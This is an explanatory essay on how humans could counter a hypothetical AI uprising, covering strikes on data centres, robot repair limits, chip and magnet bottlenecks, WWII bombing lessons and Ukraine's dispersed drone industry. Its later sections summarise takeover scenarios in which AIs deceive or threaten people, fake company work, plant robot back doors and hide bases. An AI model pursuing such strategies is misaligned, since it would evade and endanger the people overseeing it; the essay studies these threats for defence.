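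Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, describes several ways the United States might stop China from being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The options in his *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, include physical sabotage and cyberattack. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option but notes that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions".

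The report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, though headlines made the report sound like a call for air strikes. Stokes also wants better ways to track who is close to AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The practical case for bombing is strong, within limits. Brookings, another Washington think tank, points out that a large AI data centre stays in one place, costs billions of dollars and is expensive to hide. Ordinary explosives can disable it.

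The most obvious objection is escalation. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also warns that if governments can label a rival's computers a strategic threat, they can do the same to its chip factories and power grids. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but Stokes also makes the point about nuclear weapons. An attacker also wouldn't know when to strike if AGI arrived gradually or out of sight, which the CNAS report acknowledges is possible.

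In a war against machines, escalation would be less of a problem if every government agreed on who the enemy was. It would still be a serious problem if the machines' software was running in a country that didn't believe the warnings or suspected the attack had another motive.

Many of the targets would be in the United States. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). People who still control a data centre can turn it off without bombing it. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a few executives could shut down most of it.

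Both proposals also aim to prevent a rival from *training* a new AI, which takes an enormous amount of computing. Using a finished model takes less. According to the Modern War Institute's analysis, serving a model's users takes about half as much power as running a training facility. A small enough model can run inside a robot. Destroying the largest data centres before an uprising might prevent anyone from creating the AI that would lead it. Destroying them after the uprising began would mainly stop the AI from improving.

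### How much computing sits in the largest sites

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has data on 99 large AI data centres. Together they have 20.4 GW of power capacity, including cooling, which is more than Ukraine needs at its winter peak. The largest site has as much computing power as about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, and the top five together have as much as about 4.85 million.

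Ninety-nine sites would be a manageable number for a large air force. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy system in 2025 used more than 500 times that number of missiles and drones. But according to Epoch AI, the sites it tracks held only 5.2 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26%, at the end of March 2026. Bombing that destroyed all of these sites that day would have left about 15 million.

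The tracked share may have risen since then, because the top five sites now hold nearly as much as all the tracked sites did in March. But those five would make up only 24% of March's world total, and a smaller share of today's larger total.

Epoch AI's researchers locate data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, but they are less likely to find those that use under 100 MW (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Together, these smaller sites can provide a lot of computing power. If a machine force built its own data centres, it would presumably not apply for permits, so permit records would not help locate them.

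The force would not need most of the world's computing either. OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's conversion of power figures the company disclosed. If humans had destroyed 90% of March's world total, the remaining 2 million would still have exceeded OpenAI's share. The surviving chips would be scattered over many small sites with slower connections between them. That would make it difficult to train a large new model, but the chips could still run copies of an existing one.

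The world also has more than ten thousand data centres of all kinds, according to the Modern War Institute. Most contain ordinary servers that are poorly suited to large AI models but could store software and pass messages between robots. That might be enough to keep a force loosely coordinated.

In peacetime, AI data centres are getting larger, which favours the attacker. The size of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch expects a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. Companies build on this scale partly because training is easier when the chips are close together. Some have shown they can link several campuses into one cluster, but this is uncommon and hasn't yet been done with the very largest systems. A machine force that expected bombing could spread its chips across more sites, at some loss of efficiency.

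But rapid growth in computing helps the defender. If a force's computing doubled every year, a strike that destroyed half of it would set the force back only one year, as long as the chip factories survived. An attacker would have to keep striking new sites as they opened, or stop the supply of chips.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where solar panels can collect sunlight almost continuously. Bombers couldn't reach them there. But the first hardware, on a satellite that the American start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025, included only one H100 chip, while the largest site on Earth has the equivalent of 1.475 million. Google has announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing, though a request that large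 is more an ambition than a firm plan to build them.

Computers in orbit could still be attacked. Satellites follow predictable paths that radar and telescopes can track, and several countries have shot down their own in tests. Destroying thousands of them would be harder, and the debris could ruin satellites that humans need. Humans could also jam the radio links to robots on the ground. The robots would still need factories and launch sites on Earth to replace lost satellites.

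## Factories and the parts that are hard to replace

A machine force that lost all its factories would get no new robots or spare parts. How long it lasted would depend on its losses in battle, how often its existing robots broke down, and whether anything could repair them.

### How long robots run between repairs

Humanoid robots have dozens of joints, each with a motor and usually gears. Every movement wears these parts a little and bends the wires that run through the joint. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. A joint that bent once a second around the clock would reach that number in less than eight months.

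One of the longest records of a humanoid doing real work comes from a BMW car plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's second-generation model ran there for more than 1,250 hours, loading sheet metal for welding. That is only about seven weeks of running day and night. The forearm, which packs many moving parts and electronics into a small, hot space, failed most often. Figure calls the hardware failures minimal but doesn't say how many there were. It has since begun retiring the whole fleet.

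Its successor, the Figure 03, took 1.5 million steps on a treadmill over 13 days in October 2026, according to Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες*. The company wanted to find out which parts would fail. A treadmill has no obstacles, and NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026) notes that the robot was attached to a power cable. In May, a team of the same robots sorted almost 250,000 parcels in about 200 hours, working in eight-hour shifts.

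Other robots have trouble with heat. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it has to stop for 10, according to an analyst quoted in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Tesla stopped ordering parts for its Optimus humanoid in mid-2025 because the joint motors overheated and the transmission parts didn't last long, Digitimes (2025) reported. The Optimus production lines are now running, but Elon Musk says engineers are still changing the design to make the robot safer and more reliable, according to TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026).

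Some faults appear only after long use. Understanding AI reports that a few Agility Robotics robots began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had gradually flexed until crouching pulled a cable loose, and standing up pushed the cable back in. A machine force would have to find faults like this without Agility's engineers.

Makers rarely publish how long their humanoids run between repairs, so any estimate of how fast a robot force would shrink depends on an assumption. If each robot worked 20 hours a day and broke down after 1,000 hours on average, about 2% of the force would break down every day. Without repairs, half of it would be out of action in five weeks.

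The force could last longer by using parts from some broken robots to repair others. If each robot had ten main parts that failed equally often, one broken robot could supply the parts to fix nine others, and the force would take nearly a year to shrink by half. But if the fault was always in a forearm, each broken robot would have only one good forearm left, so the force could repair only half of its broken robots and would shrink by half in about ten weeks.

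People still do most of this repair work. Boston Dynamics' Atlas can change its own battery but needs regular maintenance, according to Infobae's *El robot humanoide que no necesita humanos* (2026). Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech's Walker S2, a Chinese factory humanoid, needs a person to change its hands or tools for different tasks.

### Could machines do without people?

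Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots already under its control. At first it would have to keep the power on and maintain its data centres. To keep growing, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and build new data centres and power stations.

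Ability alone isn't enough to meet this definition. An AI might know how to run a power plant with robots, but if people ran all the plants until they died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots in time.

Cotra wrote at the beginning of 2026 that there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that it was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects it to take much longer. In their 2026 debate for the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee's median forecast was 50 years. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would happen within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never would.

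Much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement is about robot hands. Lee doubts that current ones come close to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. Cotra thinks robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies. She also wonders whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle might be cost rather than knowledge.

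Some recent evidence supports each view. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, though not human touch. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) reports that, by one measure, language models' ability to control robots is doubling every two months. Cotra would expect this if better software were the main thing missing. The same article reports that language models have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while robots still struggle to fold a sheet.

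Repairing other machines would be harder than folding a sheet. According to Understanding AI, a roboticist published a challenge in September 2025 consisting of 15 tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. The start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within months, but its robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. In August 2026 another start-up, Skild AI, said its model could learn a task of up to ten minutes from one video, but rebuilding an engine takes hours. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) warns against assuming that a skill learned in one setting will work in another.

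Lee's second objection is durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. Factory owners are strict about breakdowns. Even a plant that runs 99% of the time loses about five hours a month, and an industry executive quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* estimates that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute.

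This is a good reason to expect companies to be slow to build humanoids in large numbers. It matters less once a force has them, because a force at war doesn't need to make a profit. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them, but he thinks it would need far more bodies than that. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion of them cheaply.

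Lee also points out that the work that keeps an industrial economy running is spread all over the world. People climb poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If robots could do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person would still have to be there to do the other 1%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these jobs at about the same time. She compares this to language models, which learned to code, write essays and answer history questions together because their training covered so much.

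Some of the knowledge needed to make chips isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Cotra replies that companies can make money by training AI to do these workers' jobs, so the AI may already have the knowledge by the time of an uprising. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Learning this way would be much harder while humans were bombing the factory.

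### Refusing to work

Machines might manage with a limited number of human helpers well before they could manage with none. Cotra describes people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head cameras and earpieces, following an AI's instructions without needing to understand the work. Lee agrees that this would be possible in theory at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but thinks that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers.

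As long as the machines need that many people, a labor strike could take the place of bombing. As multipliercg argues, an AI that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. A labor strike wouldn't stop the robots at once, but repairs, spare parts and eventually electricity would run short.

The machines could try to force people to work. If one robot could guard ten workers, ten million workers would need a million guards, far more humanoids than companies have ever shipped, but a thousand workers would need only a hundred guards. Cotra worries about the stage when the machines need so few workers, because a small group of coerced people or willing collaborators could keep them going no matter how many others refused.

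Companies already plan to give robots some of this work. China's State Grid, which runs most of the country's electricity network, announced plans in April 2026 to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations, according to Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). In September, UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou where robots help build other robots. They carry parts and materials, and robotic arms help with the final assembly, according to Fronda's *Fabryka przyszłości już działa* (2026). But people work there too, and Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that UBTech hasn't disclosed how much the robots do by themselves.

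The co-founder of one robotics lab told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Even if that forecast is right, such a robot would still need someone to supply the parts.

Once the machines no longer needed people, attacking the factories would matter much more. But robots that could run a factory without help could probably also repair it.

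### What bombing did to German industry

Attackers could stop a hundred factories by destroying one supplier, if they can find a bottleneck. A bottleneck is a part, machine or skill that production needs and few places supply. The Allies tried this against Germany in the Second World War, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined the plants and their records to find out how well it had worked.

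One of the first bottlenecks they chose was ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines and other machines turn with little friction. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the plants, and September's output was 35% of the previous level. But the Americans lost 36 of those bombers, and they lost 62 of the 228 they sent on a second raid on 14 October. They didn't attack the town again for four months.

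The Germans used that time to spread production over more sites, redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing and draw on large stocks. Many of the machines had survived under the ruins of their buildings. The Allies dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on Schweinfurt in all, but by the autumn of 1944 output was back to its level before the raids. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

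Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, believed the Allies had missed a great opportunity by not attacking ball-bearing production continuously. *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter from a history of the American bombing campaign, quotes him as saying after the war that such attacks would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it completely after four. The chapter adds that bearings became so scarce that some factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch them.

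The economist J. K. Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, took the opposite view. In an essay in Outlook India, he called the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless".

The production records support Galbraith's judgment of the raids that took place. Speer was guessing what would have happened if the raids had continued. Nobody can check that guess, and the Americans couldn't have tested it in 1943. At October's loss rate, only 28% of the bomber force would have been left after four raids.

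A modern attacker might be able to keep up the attacks. During the Second World War, only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of the aiming point. Many guided weapons now land within a few metres, so an attacker would need far fewer flights to hit the same building. Destroying the heavy machines inside could still take several hits.

Attacks on aircraft factories had even less lasting effect. In the second half of 1943, the Allies dropped 5,092 tons of bombs on 14 plants, and monthly deliveries of the main German fighter fell from 725 in July to 357 in December. Bad weather and moving production to new sites caused part of the drop. The Allies dropped another 3,636 tons in the last week of February 1944, but the German air force received more aircraft in March than it had in January. It received almost 40,000 in all of 1944, compared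 with 15,596 in 1942.

One reason was that the Allies mainly bombed plants that made airframes, the bodies of the aircraft. Germany had much more spare capacity for airframes than for engines, so airframes weren't a bottleneck.

The German air force lost control of the sky in the spring of 1944 despite all these new aircraft, partly because it was losing experienced pilots faster than it could train replacements. A machine force wouldn't have this weakness, because it could copy one drone's flight software to every new drone.

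### The bottleneck that worked

Oil was a much better target. Germany got all its aviation petrol from thirteen synthetic fuel plants and, in small amounts, from three newer ones. The Allies began attacking these plants in May 1944. By September, the plants' monthly output of all fuels had dropped from 316,000 tons to 17,000, and their monthly output of aviation petrol had dropped from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000.

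The synthetic fuel plants were too large and complex to split up quickly, and the Allies bombed them again whenever they restarted. The largest, Leuna, stopped production after a raid on 12 May. Several thousand workers got part of it running again in about ten days, but another raid followed on 28 May. In all, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped more than 18,000 tons of bombs on it, about one and a half times as much as on Schweinfurt. From the first raid until the end of the war, the plant averaged 9% of its capacity.

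Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months. In February and March 1945, its army gathered 1,200 tanks to stop a Soviet advance, but the tanks ran out of petrol and Soviet forces overran them. The bombing also cut the supply of nitrogen for explosives, because the fuel plants made that too. Some factories had to fill shells partly with rock salt.

Germany used as many as 350,000 workers to repair and replace its oil plants. According to Epoch AI, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though they could make up for some of this by working 20 hours a day. At those speeds and hours, matching 350,000 people working ten hours a day would take between 525,000 and 1.75 million robots. A force with fewer robots to spare would probably recover more slowly than Germany did.

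The Survey concluded that no single attack had permanently stopped an essential industry, but individual plants could be more fragile. A large Opel factory, one of three that made most of Germany's trucks, never recovered from a single raid in August 1944.

The Allies might have had similar success against power stations, but they never made them a main target. They believed, wrongly according to the Survey, that Germany could make up for losses in one area by sending power from another. German officials knew that their electricity supply was precarious and worried that the Allies would find out. The 45 largest power stations had almost 40% of the country's generating capacity, and the largest 95 had more than half. The Survey thought that destroying a substantial part of this capacity would have seriously affected war production.

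That judgement is about a campaign that never took place, and the survival of Ukraine's grid is a reason for caution. But Ukraine's allies were making most of its heavier weapons. A shortage would do more harm to a machine force that had to make everything itself.

The most damaging attacks were on transport. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944 but only 214,000 in the first days of March 1945. Coal couldn't reach the factories, and finished weapons couldn't reach the army. Spreading production over more sites had protected it from bombs at first, but it also meant moving more parts between them.

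German leaders worried more about attacks on oil, steel, power and transport than about attacks on the factories that made finished weapons. Likewise, someone trying to stop robot production would do better to attack the suppliers than the assembly plants.

### Chips, motors and magnets

Robot assembly plants are easier to replace than the plants that make some of the robots' parts. China has more than 150 humanoid companies, and Khaleej Times reports that one new assembly plant in Beijing went from planning to production in four months. But many of these companies depend on the same industrial base. Chinese makers shipped 95% of the roughly 20,000 humanoids sold in 2025, and a vice-president of UBTech told Fronda that mass production can't exist without China's supply chain. He has an interest in promoting Chinese industry, but the sales figures support his claim.

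Advanced chips come from the fewest suppliers. Cotra points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC is the bottleneck even for companies like Google that design their own AI chips. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Like the German oil plants, chip factories are enormous, complicated and hard to split up. Lee's thought experiment suggests that recovery could take a very long time if humans destroyed these factories and the experienced staff refused to help.

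The chips already in data centres could go on working for years. Destroying every advanced chip factory would keep a machine force from expanding its computing, but it would have little effect on the robots already in action. Robots also need many simpler chips to control their motors and sensors, and far more factories can make those.

Motors and gears wear out, so a shortage of them would probably affect a robot force sooner. Most electric motors spin fast but weakly, and gears turn this into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A few companies, mostly Japanese, have long dominated the market for the most precise gears, though Chinese makers have been catching up.

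Motors and gears are also easier to substitute. Hindustan Times notes that the consumer drone industry makes small, strong motors that engineers can adapt for robot arms and fingers. Lee thinks that even robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. A machine force short of precision gears could likewise redesign its equipment, as Germany did to use other bearings.

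The strongest small motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of these magnets. *Elon Musk's Optimus boast in doubt as humanoid robot production plans halted* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) describes Tesla's trouble getting them for its Optimus robots in 2025, when China was restricting exports. Optimus production has since started, so the shortage caused a delay at most. A machine force that controlled the Chinese factories wouldn't face export limits, but much of its magnet supply would be in one country, where humans could concentrate their attacks.

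Even then, the force might have a large stock of rare-earth magnets in electric cars. There are tens of millions of these cars, and the motor often contains a kilogram or more of the magnets. The force would have to collect the cars and rework the magnets into the right shapes, which takes skill and equipment. It could also use weaker magnets, but the motors would be heavier and drain the robots' batteries faster.

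Nobody knows exactly which of these parts would run out first. According to multipliercg, it is an open research question whether robots need any component that only one country or company can make. Cotra wants a detailed map of everything that AI production depends on, showing which steps still need people. Without one, attackers could repeat the Allies' mistake in Germany, when they bombed airframe plants that had spare capacity but left the overstretched power stations alone.

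## Production spread across many small makers

After the Allies began bombing them, Germany's aircraft and ball-bearing makers spread their production over more sites, which military planners call dispersal. A machine force that expected an attack could disperse its production in advance, using hundreds of workshops instead of a few large plants, so that no single strike could destroy much of it.

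Dispersal differs from concealment, which stops an attacker from finding a site, and from hardening, which helps a site survive a hit, for example by putting it underground. Some industries also have spare capacity, so if they lose a few sites, the others can make up the lost output by working longer hours or using idle machines.

### Forty strikes on ten sites or five hundred

Suppose an attacker can carry out forty strikes, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the industry has ten equal sites, the attacker can strike each one four times. Each site then has a one in sixteen chance of surviving, so on average the attacker destroys about 94% of the industry.

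If the same industry has 500 equal sites, the attacker can strike only forty of them and will destroy about twenty, or 4%. Destroying 94% of the sites would take 2,000 strikes.

The other kinds of protection help too. If concealment kept the attacker from finding four of the ten large sites, 40% of the industry would survive even if the other six were lost. If hardening reduced each strike's chance of success to 20%, four strikes per site would destroy about 59% of the industry instead of 94%. Spare capacity helps the 500-site industry most. If all its sites normally ran at half capacity, it could lose twenty without reducing output. The ten-site industry could double production at its surviving sites, but it would still make only about 12% of its former output.

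The example assumes that the sites are equal and don't share a bottleneck, such as a single factory that makes all their motors.

### Ukraine's drone makers

Ukraine's drone industry is the best modern test of dispersal because most of its growth came under bombardment. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study of the industry's suppliers, estimates that Ukraine had seven drone makers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. Martins's *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry* counts 50 to 60 companies in 2021, presumably by a broader definition, but even from that starting point the increase would be roughly tenfold.

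Ukraine's output rose from 800,000 drones in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The government planned to build 7 million in 2026. Other figures for that year range from 5 million to the 10 million a year that Zelensky gave in July, all higher than the 2025 estimate.

*In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that deliveries of first-person-view drones to the Ukrainian defense ministry's procurement agency were nearly 3.7 times those of a year earlier, an increase of nearly 270%. The headline of *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) misstates this widely reported figure, suggesting that total production more than quadrupled. The ministry gave part of the credit to foreign support, so the increase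 partly reflects the agency having more money to spend.

The industry grew while Russia was bombing the electricity grid. Assembling small drones takes little power. Air Force Times describes a French company's trailer-mounted workshops, which can make up to ten drones an hour and run on a generator for 19 hours.

Ukraine spread out some of its production deliberately. According to Horobets, in *Ukraine's industry after four years of full-scale war*, Ukraine divided its new production of artillery shells among several locations in 2022 to protect it from missiles, and officials say it reached industrial scale by the end of that year. Ukraine now makes about 1,000 interceptor drones a day to destroy other drones in the air. Zelensky says hundreds of makers share the work so that no single strike can cripple the supply, and that they could make twice as many drones if Ukraine had the money.

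Much of the rest of this spread was unplanned. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) explains that early in the war, when the army was short of drones, volunteers raised money and assembled them in makeshift home workshops. OPB's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes one in the basement flat of a Kyiv building. Its organiser knew of at least 15 others in the city.

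A small basement workshop is hardly worth attacking with a long-range drone. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the cost of a first-person-view drone at $300 to $400 and that of a Russian Shahed attack drone at up to $50,000. At those prices, 100 finished drones in a basement would be worth $30,000 to $40,000, so a Shahed that destroyed them could cost Russia more than Ukraine lost.

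But Ukraine's drone makers vary widely in output. Just Security counts only 40 to 50 market leaders among the more than 500 companies. If 45 leaders made 80% of the drones, each at a single site, forty strikes on those sites with a 50% chance of success would destroy about 36% of production, compared with 4% if all the companies produced equally.

The leading companies can protect themselves by spreading production across many sites. *Ukraine becoming the 'Silicon Valley' of defense* (Kullab and Lukatsky, 2025) reports that Fire Point, which makes long-range drones, has dozens of secret factories. In August 2025 the company was making about 100 drones a day and sending them to the front in ordinary-looking trucks. Many Ukrainian arms companies work underground or hide in civilian areas, with air defences nearby. This has put the neighbours in danger, and many Ukrainians have died in attacks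 probably aimed at weapons plants.

A machine force might choose cities for the same reason, and it would have less reason to worry about the people living nearby. Humans would then have to decide how many people they were willing to kill to destroy a workshop that made perhaps 20 drones a day.

### What strikes on drone factories achieved

Russia has destroyed some important sites. Velhan's *Russia destroys major drone manufacturing plant in Ukraine* reports that in one attack, drones wrecked the main plant supplying Lasar's Group, an elite Ukrainian drone unit, and burned about $35 million worth of equipment, including a large stock of weapons. Russia stepped up such attacks in the spring of 2026. Forbes Hrvatska's *Kako sada Rusija i Ukrajina uništavaju dronove* reports that Russia concentrated on makers of long-range drones, especially around Kyiv.

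Long-range drones are a sensible target because fewer companies make them. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) counts just over 11 makers, which together can make more than 33,000 a year. Even a short interruption can matter, since both armies often use drones almost as soon as they leave the factory. When journalists visited Fire Point, dozens of finished drones were due to leave within 72 hours.

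Still, the attacks haven't stopped the industry from growing. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn conclude that Russia has been unable to "meaningfully degrade" Ukraine's drone production, and they think its many workshops are part of the reason. According to an analysis in Forbes, summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, strikes on drone factories are likely to reduce supply for a time without deciding the war, since both countries have large production networks that can repair damage quickly and get parts from abroad.

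Russia's drone industry has also grown under attack, even though it relies on some very large plants, so dispersal can't be the whole explanation. In April and early May 2026, Ukraine repeatedly struck the Alabuga industrial zone, where Russia assembles Shahed-type drones. By September, Russia had added five production halls there, according to *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026). Another drone plant, in Taganrog, caught fire after a Ukrainian attack in January, according to *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* (Aris, 2026). Ukraine attacked it again with cruise missiles in April, presumably because it was still working or could be repaired.

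Alabuga is more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and the drones that can fly that far carry small warheads. Fire Point's main model carries 60 kilograms of explosive, which can start a fire but is unlikely to demolish a large hall. Both industries may have survived partly because their attackers had too few heavy weapons. An air force that could fly freely over its targets would do much more damage to a plant like Alabuga. It would also destroy more workshops, but only after finding them.

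Nobody outside the Russian military knows how many of its strikes were aimed at drone makers, and nobody knows how many drones Ukraine would have built without the strikes. Rising output shows that the attacks failed to stop the industry, but they may have slowed its growth.

### What a workshop can't make

A small drone is unusually easy to assemble. It has a frame, a battery, a camera, some electronics and typically four motors that turn the propellers without gears. A workshop could perhaps assemble a humanoid from finished joints, but making the joints and their gears takes better machines and more skill. A workshop cannot make advanced chips.

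Small makers also struggle to keep their products consistent. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models, which differ widely in quality and operation. According to Just Security, some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them. A machine force could reduce this problem by sending every workshop the same design and instructions, though its robots would still need the same tools and parts.

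Those parts have to travel. If each of 500 workshops received one delivery and sent out one shipment a week, humans would have 1,000 journeys a week to follow or attack. Factories that fit inside a shipping container would still need deliveries. A Finnish company sells one for $2.4 million and says it can make up to 50 interceptor drones a day with a crew of three, so twenty such factories could in theory match Ukraine's daily output. But analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, point out that the container can print only the drone's body. Trucks still have to bring the motors, batteries, radios and sensors, Air Force Times reports.

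Most of Ukraine's workshops likewise assemble parts made by others. At the beginning of 2024, China supplied nearly 90% of Ukraine's imported drone parts by value. In the first half of 2025 its share was about 38%, and suppliers in the European Union had replaced most of the Chinese ones, according to the Snake Island Institute. Horowitz and colleagues present 38% as the share of Ukraine's drones that rely on Chinese parts, but the institute's figure is a share of import value. Of the 30 companies the institute surveyed, 29 still bought some parts from China.

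Ukrainian companies make only 25% of the flight controllers and 14% of the electric motors for the country's first-person-view drones, Euromaidan Press reports. Ukraine can now build a drone without any parts imported from China, but it won't mass-produce such drones soon because Chinese parts are much cheaper, according to DroneXL (2026). Some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times more, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI. Even those parts may contain Chinese raw materials.

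Ukraine could also count on foreign money. The EU paid it 1.2 billion euros for drones and missiles on 7 October 2026 alone. A machine force with its own mines and factories might not need money, but it would have to make everything Ukraine buys.

### Who runs the workshops

If people run the workshops and fill orders for the machines, humans have less drastic options than bombing. They can tell the owners who their customer is, pay them to stop, or make it illegal to supply the machines.

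Such measures disrupted Ukraine's drone production but did not stop it from growing. China tightened its export rules for drones and parts several times from 2023 onwards, and 40% of the makers in the Snake Island survey reported delays in deliveries from China. Some parts tripled in price. But Ukraine's output nearly doubled in 2025, partly because companies bought through countries such as Poland and Vietnam. One manufacturer said that this added only 1–2% to the price and that the delays were a bigger problem.

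Buying a supplier can work better than banning its exports. The founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month. Before he could close the deal, Russian buyers took over the factory. Without a missile strike, Ukraine lost access to enough motors for about 25,000 drones a month, at four motors per drone.

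These measures fail if the owners don't know who they are working for. A machine force could order frames from one company and circuit boards from another, and pay both through front companies run by humans. Once fighting began, an owner with a large unexplained order for drone parts would have good reason to be suspicious, but the machines might already have a stockpile. They could also threaten owners who tried to stop supplying them.

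Workshops run entirely by machines would have no human workers to warn or pay. They would also be harder to find than workshops with human workers. Five hundred workshops with ten workers each would employ 5,000 people, any of whom might talk to a neighbour or call the police. Fully automated workshops would be a later problem, arising when machines may be close to self-sufficient.

### Could the machines hide a base?

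Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes blog essay, argues that AI systems could set up bases that humans couldn't or wouldn't destroy. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have roughly human abilities, exist in huge numbers and work together against humanity. He accepts that if they rebelled openly too soon, humans could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", one or more properties where they could safely run servers and build robots.

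AIs could recruit people to rent property for them, through promises, deception or threats. The site would then officially belong to humans, and the authorities might not notice anything wrong. The AIs could also use a company's servers as their headquarters while pretending to do the company's work. If they already operated many military drones, they might defend some territory openly or make a deal with a government.

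Karnofsky thinks that once the AIs had a headquarters, they could protect it by putting it underground or splitting it among many sites. They could also get people to build robots with hidden back doors that would let the AIs take control later. They could acquire enough weapons and human allies to deter an attack, much as some small countries do today. Humans might know that the AIs were gathering resources and breaking rules but disagree about how dangerous they were.

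Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative, and they are more convincing for software than for factories. A modest building can hold the servers for a great many AIs, but a robot factory needs regular deliveries of parts and materials, and so do its suppliers.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI without some exotic new technology would need ordinary robots, factories and power stations to survive without people, and that humans would see these and attack before they were finished. His main objection is size. To replace the human economy, the robot economy would have to grow to a comparable size, and he thinks it could be difficult to hide.

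A robot economy's electricity use alone would reveal it. The world uses roughly 3,500 GW on average, so a robot economy only 1% as large would need about 35 GW, nearly as much as Ukraine's entire available generating capacity before the invasion. Building underground would protect the machines from bombs, but Turchin points out that they would have no sunlight for solar power. They would also have to release heat, which satellites can detect.

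A much smaller base might be enough to keep a war going. A thousand robots with a warehouse of spare parts could hide for months and wouldn't need a chip factory. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for a base like this, while Turchin's applies to a force that intends to operate without humans permanently.

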